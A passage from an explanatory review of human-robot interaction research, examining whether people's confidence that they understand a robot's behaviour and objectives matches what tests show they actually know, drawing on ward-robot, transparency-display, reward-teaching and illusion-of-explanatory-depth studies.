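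Three of these four people phrased their answer as a question or added words like "maybe", so they seem to have known they were guessing. The yes-or-no question did not let them express such doubts. All four may have said yes to it, or all may have been among the six in their group who said they did not understand.

The scoring has weaknesses too. One person marked all the answers, which kept the standard the same but leaves no way to tell how far a second marker would have agreed. Answers that borrowed a label from the screen could also have shown the marker which group the writer was in. In the museum, the researchers counted the reworded question about stopping, which should have raised the maximum score from six to eight, but they still report scores out of six. The museum scores may not be on quite the same scale as the video scores. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two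 museum groups, but those groups also differed in other ways. The visitors who saw the display were eight years younger on average, and nine of them were science and technology graduates, compared with five in the other group.

### Later studies of displays

Later work gives some support for the improvement in knowledge. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had the robot speak its decisions aloud, for situations where a screen would be impractical. People's understanding improved about as much as it had with the screen.

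In 2019 Alexandros Rotsidis, Wortham and colleagues moved the display to a phone. When a user pointed the camera at R5, the app drew the list of drives beside it. The researchers asked 45 people, about half of whom had the app, what they thought the robot was doing. They concluded that the app significantly improved understanding, but they did not score the answers and quoted only a random selection. One app user wrote that R5 was exploring and trying to detect humans. Another wrote that it was occasionally taking pictures, and so did someone without the app.

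The researchers did not ask people whether they understood the robot, so this study cannot show how claims of understanding relate to knowledge. They asked instead whether people would trust a robot like it in their home. Twenty people in each group answered, and 17 of those with the app said yes, compared with 11 of those without it. Without test scores, nobody can tell whether the people with the app had learned anything that justified their greater trust.

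Researchers at Bowling Green State University and New York University tested a similar phone overlay that showed a robot's goals, planned routes and safety zones. According to NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot’s Eyes*, people became significantly better at anticipating the robot's actions and identifying hazards. Predictions are harder than descriptions to copy from a label, but the planned route on the overlay does show where the robot will go next.

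### Five weeks on the ward

R5's observers had only minutes to form an opinion, but the 31 staff in the study by Gebellí and colleagues (9 nurses and 22 nursing assistants) worked alongside their robot day and night while it made 7,656 visits to patients' rooms. The staff answered the same questionnaire before a hands-on tutorial, straight after it, and then weekly for five weeks. Because of holidays and irregular shifts, only about 15 people took part in each round, giving 105 questionnaires in all.

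In the questionnaire, people first rated how well they understood the robot overall. They then answered six questions with five options each, and after each answer they rated how sure they were from 1 to 7. People who felt they understood the robot overall also tended to feel sure of their specific answers. The correlation between the overall rating and the average of the six specific ratings was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match.

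The researchers divided the questions according to whether a participant had had any chance to learn the answer.

| Question | How staff could learn the answer |
|---|---|
| What happens after someone presses "I handle it"? (asked twice, as Q1 and Q4) | From the tutorial |
| What will the robot do after a closed-door alarm? (Q2) | By working near the robot |
| What should you do when the robot is obstructed? (Q5) | By working near the robot |
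| How does the robot detect a standing person? (Q3) | By pressing "explain me more" and getting the relevant explanation |
| How does the robot detect closed doors? (Q6) | By pressing "explain me more" and getting the relevant explanation |

They called a question "learnable" if the participant had already had that chance, and "unlearnable" otherwise. Q2 and Q5 were therefore unlearnable at the tutorial but became learnable for staff who had worked with the robot. To compare ratings with scores, they converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing among five options gives an expected score of 0.20.

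| | Average rating (0 to 1) | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable, before and after the tutorial | 0.14 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.42 |
| Unlearnable, before and after the tutorial | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| Learnable, up to a week of work and a month or more | 0.36 → 0.58 | 0.30 → 0.37 |
| Unlearnable, up to a week of work and a month or more | 0.27 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.17 |

Before the tutorial, staff scored close to chance and rated their understanding of the robot near the bottom of the scale, so their self-reports were about right.

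The tutorial taught participants about the button, and both their confidence ratings and their scores on it went up. Their average confidence also rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on the four questions the tutorial had not covered, while their accuracy on those questions went from 0.24 to 0.30. For the 19 people who answered both times, that is an increase from about 18 to 23 correct answers out of 76, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.37).

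The ratings were of some use, however. On the original scale, 0.41 is about 3.5 out of 7, so after the tutorial the average person was still slightly more unsure than sure. Staff were also surer of what the tutorial had covered, at 0.53, than of what it had not, so their confidence carried over only partly to things they had not learned.

After a month or more at work, staff answered only 37 per cent of the learnable questions correctly, although they had had a chance to learn every answer. Their average rating for these questions was 0.58. They scored no better than guessing on the unlearnable questions, but their rating for them was 0.45, compared with 0.27 among people in their first week. The researchers found none of these differences between the first week and later to be statistically significant.

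The results were clearer when the researchers looked at how many hours each person had been logged in to the robot's app. For the unlearnable questions, ratings rose with hours of use (r = 0.30) while accuracy fell (r = −0.40). For the learnable ones, ratings rose strongly (r = 0.62), but accuracy rose only slightly (r = 0.10), which could well be chance.

Gebellí and colleagues expected accuracy on the unlearnable questions to stay level, but it fell. People who guess at random don't get worse with practice, so a real fall would mean that staff were settling on particular wrong answers. The researchers attribute the fall to the robot behaving differently from what people intuitively expect, with nothing in their work to correct those expectations. For example, a nurse who believes the robot looks for door handles gets the same closed-door alert as a colleague who knows the real rule.

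Staff also said where each answer came from: the tutorial, using the robot, the "explain me more" button, another person, or a guess. Before the tutorial, they mostly said they were guessing. Over the following weeks, they credited more answers to using the robot, especially answers they felt moderately or very sure of. But throughout the study, they said they had guessed a fairly large share of the answers they gave a middling rating of 3 to 5.

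Gebellí and colleagues take this to mean that people can feel fairly sure of something they have only imagined. But a 4 out of 7 may have meant only "this sounds plausible". If so, some of the rise in ratings came from staff who went from having no idea to having a reasonable guess, and who would not have told a supervisor they knew the answer.

### How far to trust the ward results

The two questions about the button are almost identical. Q1 has the alarm stopping "in all phones" and Q4 "in all other phones", and the remaining options differ only in wording. They were the only questions whose answers staff could learn at the tutorial, so the gain from 0.13 to 0.42 reflects one fact tested twice. Staff who had just used the system in the tutorial still got it wrong more often than right. One wrong option was that a live picture from the robot would appear. Since every alert comes with a picture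 from the robot's camera, some people who knew how to use the button may have chosen that option.

The paper is also inconsistent about which questions became learnable at work. Its table lists Q2 and Q5, but the text twice names Q2 and Q4. The table is probably right, because Q4 was already learnable from the tutorial, and staff received instructions whenever the robot's path was blocked, which is the subject of Q5. If so, the scores for unlearnable questions during the five weeks rest on at most two questions, both about how the robot detects things. If the researchers followed the text instead, those scores also include Q5, which staff had ample opportunity to learn.

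Even those two questions became learnable for some people. When a nurse pressed "explain me more" and read how the robot detects doors, the question about doors moved into the learnable group for her. After many hours of use, the answers still counted as unlearnable therefore came from people who had never asked for the explanation. If the staff who asked also tended to guess better, removing their answers from the unlearnable group would make its accuracy appear to fall with use even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

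The correlations with hours of use come from 67 questionnaires filled in by at most 31 people. The researchers treated every questionnaire as independent, although a nurse who was overconfident in week two was probably also overconfident in week three. If the 67 questionnaires held only as much information as 31 independent ones, the rise in ratings for unlearnable questions would no longer be significant (p of about 0.10), but the fall in accuracy still would be (p of about 0.03). The true p-values probably lie between these and the ones calculated for 67 independent questionnaires.

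One of the published figures is also wrong. A correlation of 0.30 in 67 observations gives a p-value of about 0.014, but the paper reports 0.004. A p-value of 0.014 is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the mistake would matter little if the answers were independent.

The comparison of staff in their first week with staff who had worked for a month or more has a larger problem. For learnable questions, the paper reports that ratings differed by 0.83 standard deviations between groups of 23 and 28, with a p-value of 0.10. With groups that large, the p-value should be about 0.005. The researchers used a test based on ranks, which can give a somewhat different result, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this big. All four p-values in this comparison would fit groups of eight or nine people, so either the reported group sizes or the tests are probably wrong. The evidence that confidence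 rose over the weeks may therefore be stronger than the researchers claim, or the groups may have been too small to show much.

The tutorial result is more solid because it compares the same 19 people before and after, and their ratings for the untaught questions rose by a large amount (1.21 standard deviations). But there was no comparison group that answered the questionnaire twice without attending the tutorial, and people may feel surer the second time simply because they have seen the questions before. Accuracy did not rise significantly, but a small gain could easily go undetected with 19 people answering four questions.

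The researchers report only averages and trends, not how often staff were right at each level of confidence, so a supervisor cannot tell whether the confidence ratings would help her decide whose answers to check. They collected the data needed to report this, since 105 questionnaires with six questions each give 630 individually rated answers.

### Other long-term studies

Several studies have followed people and robots for longer than five weeks, but to answer other questions. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* describes 70 robots that researchers placed in people's homes for up to six months. Users' evaluations of the robot dropped at first and later rose. For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months to see how people used the robots once the novelty had worn off. Opinions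 and habits can change without people learning anything about how the robot works, so tracking them is a poor substitute for testing what people understand.

*Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack*, by Rueben, Klow and colleagues, is the study closest to the one on the ward. The researchers built a robot that stored people's shoes during a yoga class, and held 28 interviews with six participants over six weeks to learn how they formed their ideas about it. The robot did not look like a person or an animal, so its appearance gave few hints about what it could do.

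Participants filled the gaps with their imagination and what they knew of other things. They credited the robot with senses in places where it had no visible sensors, and they formed opinions about whether it was autonomous or remotely controlled. Some updated their ideas faster than others. The study had only six participants and no scores, so it cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers meant it as a source of hypotheses.

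The study by Rueben and colleagues included two things that were missing on the ward. Participants experimented with the robot, which let them discover that they were wrong. A nurse could do the same by leaving a trolley across an open doorway and waiting for the alert. The researchers also changed the robot's rules of behaviour every two weeks, so a participant who had worked out the first set correctly could be wrong in the third week and feel just as sure as before. The same could happen to the owner of any robot whose manufacturer updates its software.

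## Why can a robot's behaviour leave its objective unclear?

People who watched R5 without the display had to infer its objective from its behaviour, and they scored poorly. This is hard partly because different objectives can produce the same behaviour. An observer may have an explanation that fits everything a robot has done so far and still be wrong about what it will do next.

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels around an office building. It prefers short routes, but it also tries not to spend much time near people. It gives each route a cost,

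cost = a × metres + b × seconds near people,

and takes the cheapest. Only the ratio b/a affects its choices, because doubling both numbers doubles every cost and leaves the same route cheapest. The ratio is the number of extra metres the robot will travel to avoid one second near people.

On Monday the robot can take a 10 m route with 4 s near people or a 14 m route with 1 s, and it takes the shorter one. If a is the weight it gives to each metre and b the weight it gives to each second near people, this choice shows only that 10a + 4b is less than 14a + b, so b/a is below 4/3. An observer assumes that the ratio is 0.5, but it is really 1. On Tuesday the options are 10 m with 10 s, or 16 m with 2 s. The table gives the weighted totals with a set to 1.

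| Route | Cost if b/a = 0.5 (observer's guess) | Cost if b/a = 1 (the robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 m and 4 s | **12** | **14** |
| Monday, 14 m and 1 s | 14.5 | 15 |
| Tuesday, 10 m and 10 s | **15** | 20 |
| Tuesday, 16 m and 2 s | 17 | **18** |

The observer was right about Monday and predicts the short route for Tuesday, but the robot takes the long one. Watching Monday's delivery a hundred more times would not have helped, because the robot makes the same choice at every ratio below 4/3. A hundred correct predictions would probably have made the observer more confident, though. The observer learns more from the wrong prediction on Tuesday than from all of those, because it shows that the ratio is above 3/4.

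This observer at least knows which two things the robot's objective includes. Someone who passes it in the corridor does not, and for them Monday's choice would also fit a robot that saves its battery or avoids carpet. People face the same ambiguity when they watch a learned agent play the video game Ms. Pac-Man and have to pick its goal from a list.

Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling both a and b would not change the robot's behaviour in any situation, so nobody needs to tell the two objectives apart. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) rewrite a complicated reward function as a simpler, equivalent one before displaying it. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) look for the smallest set of demonstrations that would narrow the possible objectives to a set of equivalent ones. Ambiguity matters when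 two objectives would produce the same behaviour in every situation the observer has seen but different behaviour in one the observer will meet later.

### Choosing what to show people

Designers who know the ratio can choose deliveries that reveal it. They could give the robot a choice between a 10 m route with 10 s near people and a 19 m route with nobody around. The robot takes the long route, which totals 19 against 20 for the short one, so the ratio must be above 0.9. If the empty route is 21 m instead, the robot takes the short one, so the ratio must be below 1.1. These two deliveries place the ratio between 0.9 and 1.1, which a hundred ordinary ones could not do. But to draw these conclusions, an observer would have to judge distances and times much more precisely than people in corridors do.

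Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tried to choose examples for learners who are imprecise in this way. They treated the observer as a Bayesian learner, who gives each possible objective a probability and updates it after every example:

P(objective | examples) ∝ P(objective) × P(example 1 | objective) × P(example 2 | objective) × …

Each factor after P(objective) on the right-hand side is how likely the observer thinks that behaviour would be if the robot had that objective. An exact learner sets this factor to 1 if the behaviour is the best possible for the objective, and to 0 otherwise. If an exact learner watching the delivery robot starts by treating the ratios 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 as equally likely, Monday's choice rules out 1.5 and 2 and leaves 0.5 and 1 at 50 per cent each.

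Huang and colleagues loosened this rule in two ways. A tolerant learner keeps any objective for which the behaviour was nearly the best. At a ratio of 1.5, Monday's short route costs 16 and the long one 15.5, so a learner who ignores differences smaller than 1 keeps 1.5 as well. Each of the three remaining ratios then has a probability of one third. A gradual learner keeps every objective but multiplies its probability by e^(−λd), where d is how far the behaviour was from the best and λ sets how much that difference counts. With λ = 1, the four ratios end up with probabilities of about 36, 36, 22 and 5 per cent.

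The researchers also had to decide what "nearly the best" means to a person. It could mean nearly the same reward, as in these calculations, a path that looks similar on the road, or just the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car instead of behind it. The tolerant and gradual rules are equivalent for strategies, so the researchers had five approximate learners to compare with the exact one.

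They tested these on a simulated self-driving car. Its objective weighed distance from the other car against acceleration, changes of speed, turning and progress towards its goal, and they set the weights so that it was not very cautious. For each kind of learner, a program searched 21,216 highway situations and chose up to ten, one at a time, to raise the probability the learner gave to the true objective as much as possible. Most situations were useless for this because the other car was out of the way. In the informative ones, the self-driving car was merging beside another car, stuck behind one, or closely followed by one.

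The program picked a single example for an exact learner. Every other objective it considered would have made the car drive at least slightly differently in that situation, so that example would be enough for the learner to identify the correct objective.

Real observers were less perfect. Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online, dropped 30 who failed an attention check, and showed each of the rest the examples chosen for one kind of learner. For each of six new situations, people then picked which of four possible paths best matched the car's driving style and rated from 1 to 7 how closely each path matched. The score for a right answer was the person's confidence in it, and the score for a wrong answer was minus that confidence, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one.

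Examples chosen for a tolerant learner who compares how paths look on the road worked best. People who saw them scored higher than people who saw the single example chosen for the exact learner (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate learners did little better than the exact one. The researchers picked the best of five before testing it, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Multiplying it by five, a strict correction, gives 0.125. They also chose the values for tolerance and λ so that the program would select several different examples, without measuring how tolerant people are.

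A driver who just rides along sees whatever traffic happens to turn up. The researchers imitated this by showing another 28 people eight randomly chosen situations. People did better with the best set of chosen examples than with the random ones, but not significantly (p = 0.23), and they seemed to do worse with the exact learner's single example. Across the groups, the number of examples people saw had almost no relation to how well they did (r = 0.03), so seeing only one example probably doesn't explain the worse result.

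Whether people had seen both of the car's strategies in a given kind of traffic mattered more. Those who had seen only one did worse on questions about the other than people who had seen neither. Someone who has watched the car cut in ahead of another vehicle apparently concludes that it always cuts in, and so has more reason to rule out the right answer than someone who has seen no example.

Huang and colleagues therefore added examples until each set covered all the strategies, and tested the new sets on 53 more people. Chosen examples with full coverage did significantly better than purely random ones (p = 0.049), but random examples with full coverage did not (p = 0.159). The researchers acknowledge that the first result might not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also report a marginal overall benefit of coverage (F = 1.82, p = 0.07), but that F would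 give a p-value of about 0.18. The figures would agree if 1.82 were a t statistic, so it may be mislabelled.

The study measured how well people thought they understood the robot by asking them to rate their confidence in each answer, but the published results combine confidence with accuracy. A person who is right four times out of six at a confidence of 6 averages 2 points, and so does a person who is right five times out of six at a confidence of 3. The first is overconfident by most standards, while the second is probably not confident enough. Combining the two measures also makes the most interesting result ambiguous. People who saw only one strategy may have made more mistakes about the other, or they may have made the same mistakes and felt surer of them.

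### Lessons, tests and corrections

Later researchers drew more on teaching methods. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lee, Admoni and Simmons chose demonstrations by considering what the learner already believed about the robot. A demonstration is then useful when the robot does something the learner doesn't expect. Tuesday's choice is a good lesson for an observer who thinks the delivery robot's ratio is 0.5, but it only confirms what someone who thinks the ratio is 0.9 would have predicted.

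This approach made people better at predicting the robot's behaviour on difficult tests but worse on easy ones, perhaps because examples aimed at subtle mistakes leave less room for the basics. The researchers also expected that introducing features of the task gradually would help, but they found no effect.

Lee and colleagues did record confidence, and their measure of test difficulty correlated well with both confidence and performance. People seem to have noticed which tests were hard for them, which gives some support to self-reports. However, this is a finding about differences between tests, and it does not show that the more confident of two people taking the same test was more often right.

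In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis that appeared online in August 2026, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people to predict how two robots would move on a small grid. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package and was penalized for each step and for driving through mud. The other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step. The mud was shown as yellow squares so that people couldn't rely on what they already thought about mud. Everybody watched the same demonstrations, with short tests and feedback in between. One group only predicted the robot's path, a second also explained their reasoning, and a third found the error in a wrong path before giving the right one.

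The wrong paths came from mistakes people made in earlier studies. A common one was to think that the taxi would rather cross mud than take two ordinary steps, and so to send it through mud that the robot would have gone around. These people understood that the taxi avoids mud but misjudged the trade-off between mud and extra steps, like the observer who gave the delivery robot a ratio of 0.5.

Narayan expected the third group to do best and the first to do worst, but found no significant difference between them on a test straight after the lesson or on a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan still writes in the abstract that the findings suggest better retention. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly by the second test while the other group got slightly worse, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.59 for correct paths). Only 30 people returned, 8 of them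 in the group that explained its reasoning, so the study could also have missed a real benefit.

After each demonstration and test, participants rated how much it had improved their understanding, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups either (p = 0.25). The ratings measure how much people thought they had improved, not how well they thought they understood, and Narayan does not compare them with the test scores. But in the pilot study, people often rated tests as more informative when the tests confirmed what they already believed. If this holds more widely, people may find lessons least useful when those lessons would correct a wrong idea of a robot.

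The written explanations are some of the best evidence that people reason about rewards. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly discussed the robot's penalties and how it traded them off. They predicted its paths better than most of the others, though the comparison groups had only one to four people each. Two people mostly tried to copy paths they had seen before, which works only in familiar situations.

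Theories of how people learn concepts also support the use of contrast. Zewe (2022), in *How to help humans understand robots*, describes a review by Serena Booth, Elena Glassman, Julie Shah and colleagues of 35 papers on human-robot teaching. They argue that people need to see a robot do the same task in different surroundings, and to see it fail, because otherwise they cannot tell where a rule stops applying. They also warn that analogies can lead people to expect human movements from a robotic arm that looks human. The review has no test results of its own on either actual or felt understanding. The driving study's result on coverage fits the review's advice about variety, but Narayan's groups were too small to establish whether showing errors helps.

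### The situations that matter most

A passenger doesn't need to know what a car would do on an empty road if every reasonable action there is safe. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only the situations in which the choice of action matters greatly. They call these critical states. A learned agent of the type they used estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and a state is critical if

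(estimate for the best action) − (average estimate over all actions) > t,

where t is a threshold that the researchers choose. When the car in front brakes hard, slowing down is far better than the average action, so the difference is large.

The list shows what the agent has learned to treat as important, and where it is wrong. Someone might see that a car treats stopping at an empty crosswalk as critical, and decide not to ride in it. Or they might notice that the list has no entry for people who cross the road elsewhere, and get ready to take over in those places.

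In an experiment with the video game Pong, 72 people either saw a set of critical states or heard only that the agent won 95 per cent of the time. Trust fell sharply when one of the states showed the agent making a wrong move, but not when an important state was missing from the set. A missing state is hard to notice, yet it may be the one a supervisor needs to know about. Almost half of the people who saw the agent act correctly in a critical state said they would still take control in a similar one.

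For the main experiment, the researchers trained two agents to steer a simulated car, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for only 3,000. The agents crashed about equally often, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people learned about both agents by seeing either ten critical states from each, a minute of ordinary driving, or randomly chosen states. Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). They were also less willing than the others to take control from either agent, which helps only in situations the car can handle.

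The participants rated their trust in the agents and said when they would intervene, but they did not rate how well they understood the agents. The study therefore shows that well-chosen examples can improve people's decisions, but not whether people knew how much they had learned.

### Measuring how well people grasp a reward function

A person can choose the right path for the wrong reason, as the observer did on Monday. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) therefore proposes testing people's beliefs about the objective as well as their predictions. In one test, people describe in their own words how the robot decides. In another, they pick the relevant features from a list and weight them. In the other two, they choose the best of several paths or produce the best path themselves.

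Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one measure of each type. For feature ranking, people put the features in order of importance, and the researchers compare every pair with the truth:

feature ranking = (pairs in both orderings) / (pairs in either ordering).

Suppose the delivery robot also avoids doors, and its priorities are doors first, then people, then distance. An observer who swaps people and distance gets two of the three pairs right. The two orderings contain four different pairs in total, because the disputed pair counts once in each order, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

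The other measure, best demonstration, scores the path a person thinks is best by how much reward it loses:

best demonstration = 1 − (best reward − person's reward) / (best reward − worst reward).

The observer's score depends on how bad the worst route in the building is. On Tuesday the robot's own route costs 18 and the observer's costs 20. If the worst route costs 30, the observer scores 1 − 2/12 = 0.83, which seems fair for a near miss. If the building had only those two routes, the same answer would score 0.

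The researchers gave people simplified maps of a reward function, some more accurate than others. In a grid task with 51 participants, scores for feature ranking and best demonstration both fell as the maps became less accurate. The correlations on the two grids were −0.83 and −0.97 for feature ranking, and −0.68 and −0.63 for best demonstration. In a colour task with 47 participants, feature-ranking scores again followed the accuracy of the map, but best-demonstration scores did not. People may have understood what the colours were worth but had trouble turning that into a path.

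Knowing an objective and being able to plan with it seem to be partly separate. In the thesis *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman tested four such measures on people and found that they fell into two groups, one measuring agreement about features and their weights and the other measuring agreement about behaviour. A researcher checking someone's claim that "I understand what the robot wants" should therefore test both. The studies by Sanneman and colleagues also asked people for their opinions, but mostly about the explanations. The 2023 experiments, for example, included seven questions on how good the explanation was.

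If the objective is a formula, designers could also tell people what it is. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), by Sanneman and Shah, found that this worked well for both simple and complex reward functions. When the reward had more features, people understood it less well and had a higher workload. Giving them all or nearly all of the information also added to the workload. For complex rewards, grouping features into broader concepts reduced the effort and improved people's opinion of the explanation. It also taught them more than any other method except stating the reward directly, so in this case people's ratings roughly agreed with their test results.

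But nobody can state an objective in plain words if its features mean nothing to people, which is often the case for agents that learn from raw images. Someone holding a door open for the delivery robot may also not work out which way it will go, even if they know its ratio is 1.

### When the robot doesn't follow its objective

Teaching by chosen examples requires a teacher who knows the objective. Huang and colleagues' driving study also assumes that the learner knows which features matter and that the car always takes the best action for its objective. These assumptions are reasonable for a simulated car whose weights the researchers set themselves, but less so for a robot that has learned from experience.

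Suppose the delivery robot's ratio is 2, which means it should go well out of its way to avoid people. But its map is missing a corridor on the long route, so it takes Monday's short route. An observer who assumes the robot is choosing the best route will mistake this error for a preference and conclude that it gives little weight to avoiding people.

This problem can arise in practice. The two driving agents in the critical-states experiment had the same reward function but different lengths of training, and they behaved differently in simple traffic. Someone who assumed that both drove as well as possible could have inferred that they had different priorities. The reward function itself may also be wrong. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which studies whether users can tell if their feedback has improved an agent, points out that even small errors in a reward function can lead to behaviour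 that nobody intended.

If the designers wrongly believe that the delivery robot keeps well away from people, a good lesson could make staff's understanding worse. The designers will pick the deliveries that show this behaviour most clearly, and staff will end up sure that the robot keeps its distance. Their answers would even count as correct on a test based on the intended objective. The tests should therefore include predictions of what the actual robot does in situations the designers didn't select for the lesson.

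## Why do people feel that they understand?

Over the weeks, the ward staff grew more confident that they understood how the robot detects closed doors, without learning how it does so. Psychologists have proposed several causes for this feeling of understanding, but they studied most of them using zippers, pens and bicycles rather than robots. The table shows how each cause might mislead a nurse and what researchers have tested it on.

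| Proposed cause | How it might mislead a nurse | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of explanatory depth | She thinks she could explain how the robot detects a closed door, but has never tried | Household devices, natural phenomena, historical events, policies |
| Confusing purpose with mechanism | She knows that the robot looks for fallen patients, and takes this for knowing how it finds them | Household devices |
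| Reading the robot as a person or a familiar role | She assumes that the robot sees what a colleague would see | Robots |
| Mistaking ease of use for knowledge | Answering alerts has become effortless, so the robot seems familiar | Coins and bicycles |
| Missing feedback | Her wrong idea about doors never leads to a surprise | Videos of a robot |

Several of these could affect the same nurse at once, and the ward study could not separate them.

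### Explanations people think they could give

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, reported in 2002 that people overestimate how well they can explain the workings of everyday things. They named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
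2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the item's mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation.
6. They rated their understanding of the items again.

Most later studies use a shorter version, in which people rate their understanding, explain, and rate it again. Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave lower ratings after trying to explain an item, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies. Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post, quotes the paper as finding that warning people about later testing reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. Carelessness with the first rating therefore cannot explain the whole drop.

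General boastfulness is also an unlikely explanation, because the fall in self-ratings depends on the kind of knowledge. It was smaller for facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also describe adults as much more accurate about these kinds of knowledge. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, found no illusion for procedures, although they dispute Rozenblit and Keil's account of the cause. If the same holds for robots, a nurse who says she knows how to answer an alert is more likely to be right than one who says she knows how the robot detects a door.

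People notice at once when they can't name a capital, but they may not notice a missing step in an explanation until they try to give it. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people carry only a rough outline of how things work, fill in details when they need them, and rely on other people's expertise for the rest. This is efficient, but it makes it easy to mistake the outline for a full understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. The ward robot's "explain me more" button could similarly lead a nurse who has never pressed it to believe they already know what it would explain.

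Gaviria and Corredor doubt that knowing a topic in outline is the only reason people overestimate their understanding. They cite a study by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, but not everyday topics. An engineer might therefore be more likely than a nurse to overestimate their understanding of a robot. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that people overrate themselves more on topics they feel they ought to know, as hospital staff might feel about hospital equipment. But when they tested this again by asking 255 students about national history, they found no direct effect.

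None of these experiments asked anyone to explain a robot, and robots might produce less of the illusion than simpler devices. Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of a device higher when more of its parts were visible. A robot's sensors and software are mostly hidden, which could make people less confident that they understand it.

### Knowing what a robot is for

A question such as "How well do you understand how the robot works?" can refer to the robot's purpose, its buttons or its inner workings. In 2010, Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla tested a more exact wording by asking some people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others how well they understood how its parts enable it to work. Zemla and Corral (2024) report in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* that ratings for the second wording started lower and fell less after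 people tried to explain. Some of the illusion in the first group may have come from people rating their knowledge of what a pen does.

Zemla and Corral tested this idea in two experiments. In the first, 329 students rated how well they understood 41 devices, from 1 to 7. Half saw photographs of whole devices, and the others saw the same devices opened up or taken apart. The average rating was 5.37 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the exposed ones, and the ratings were almost the same only for the spray bottle. But a photograph of an engine may lower someone's rating simply because it shows parts they don't recognize.

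In the second experiment, the researchers removed the pictures and split 381 students into three groups. The first group judged true-or-false statements about purposes, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. The second judged statements about mechanisms, such as that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. The statements were unrelated to the devices, and the third group judged none. The mechanism group gave an average rating of 4.84, compared with 5.10 for the purpose group and 5.11 for the third group.

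The last two figures are almost identical, which fits the idea that people think about purpose unless something prompts them otherwise. Zemla and Corral warn against concluding much from the lack of a difference. The statements about mechanisms were also harder, so they may have lowered people's confidence in general. The researchers suggest checking this with difficult maths problems, which would challenge people without making them think about mechanisms. Neither experiment tested what the students knew about the devices, so the lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate.

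To see whether people confuse knowing what a thing is for with knowing how it works, Rozenblit and Keil asked about earthquakes and tides, which have no purpose. People overrated their understanding of these too, and the difference from devices was only marginally significant. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the confusion was a small factor.

This may matter more for robots, since a robot's purpose seems to explain so much of what it does. "It is looking for people" fits almost any movement R5 made, even those it made to avoid a wall. An answer that fits so much can feel like an explanation of how the robot works, although it leaves out the sensors and the rules.

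### Seeing a guard, or a colleague

People also form expectations of a robot from what they already know. Researchers at the University of Central Florida tested how these expectations affected 120 observers. They told some that a robot was a security guard, told others that it was a groundskeeper, and told the rest nothing about its role. The robot then behaved like a guard or a groundskeeper, and the observers interpreted its movements.

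Observers who expected the right role were significantly more accurate than those who expected no particular role. Expecting the wrong role made observers less accurate in some circumstances, and left them sure of their wrong interpretations. The researchers thought this depended on how easily the expected role could explain the robot's actions. If a robot drove slowly along a fence to inspect the grass, for example, someone expecting a guard could think it was patrolling. If it stopped to trim a hedge, the same person would have reason to reconsider.

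This experiment is stronger evidence about causes than the ward study because the researchers changed what people expected and recorded both their accuracy and how sure they were. It also shows that expectations are often useful. Introducing a hospital robot as a "night guard" helps staff interpret it quickly, but they may also expect it to watch places where it never looks.

Even someone who knows a robot's role may misjudge what it can see and hear. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) call this the perceptual belief problem. To predict what a robot will do, people must work out what it has perceived, and its senses may be very different from theirs. A nurse may assume that the ward robot can't see in a dark room because she can't, even though its thermal camera works without light.

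Thellman and Ziemke showed people a video of a humanoid robot behind two baskets, one of which held a ball. Someone drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other basket. An experimenter then asked the robot where the ball was, and it answered by pointing. Before the robot moved, an eye tracker recorded which of its arms people looked at, since this showed where they expected it to point.

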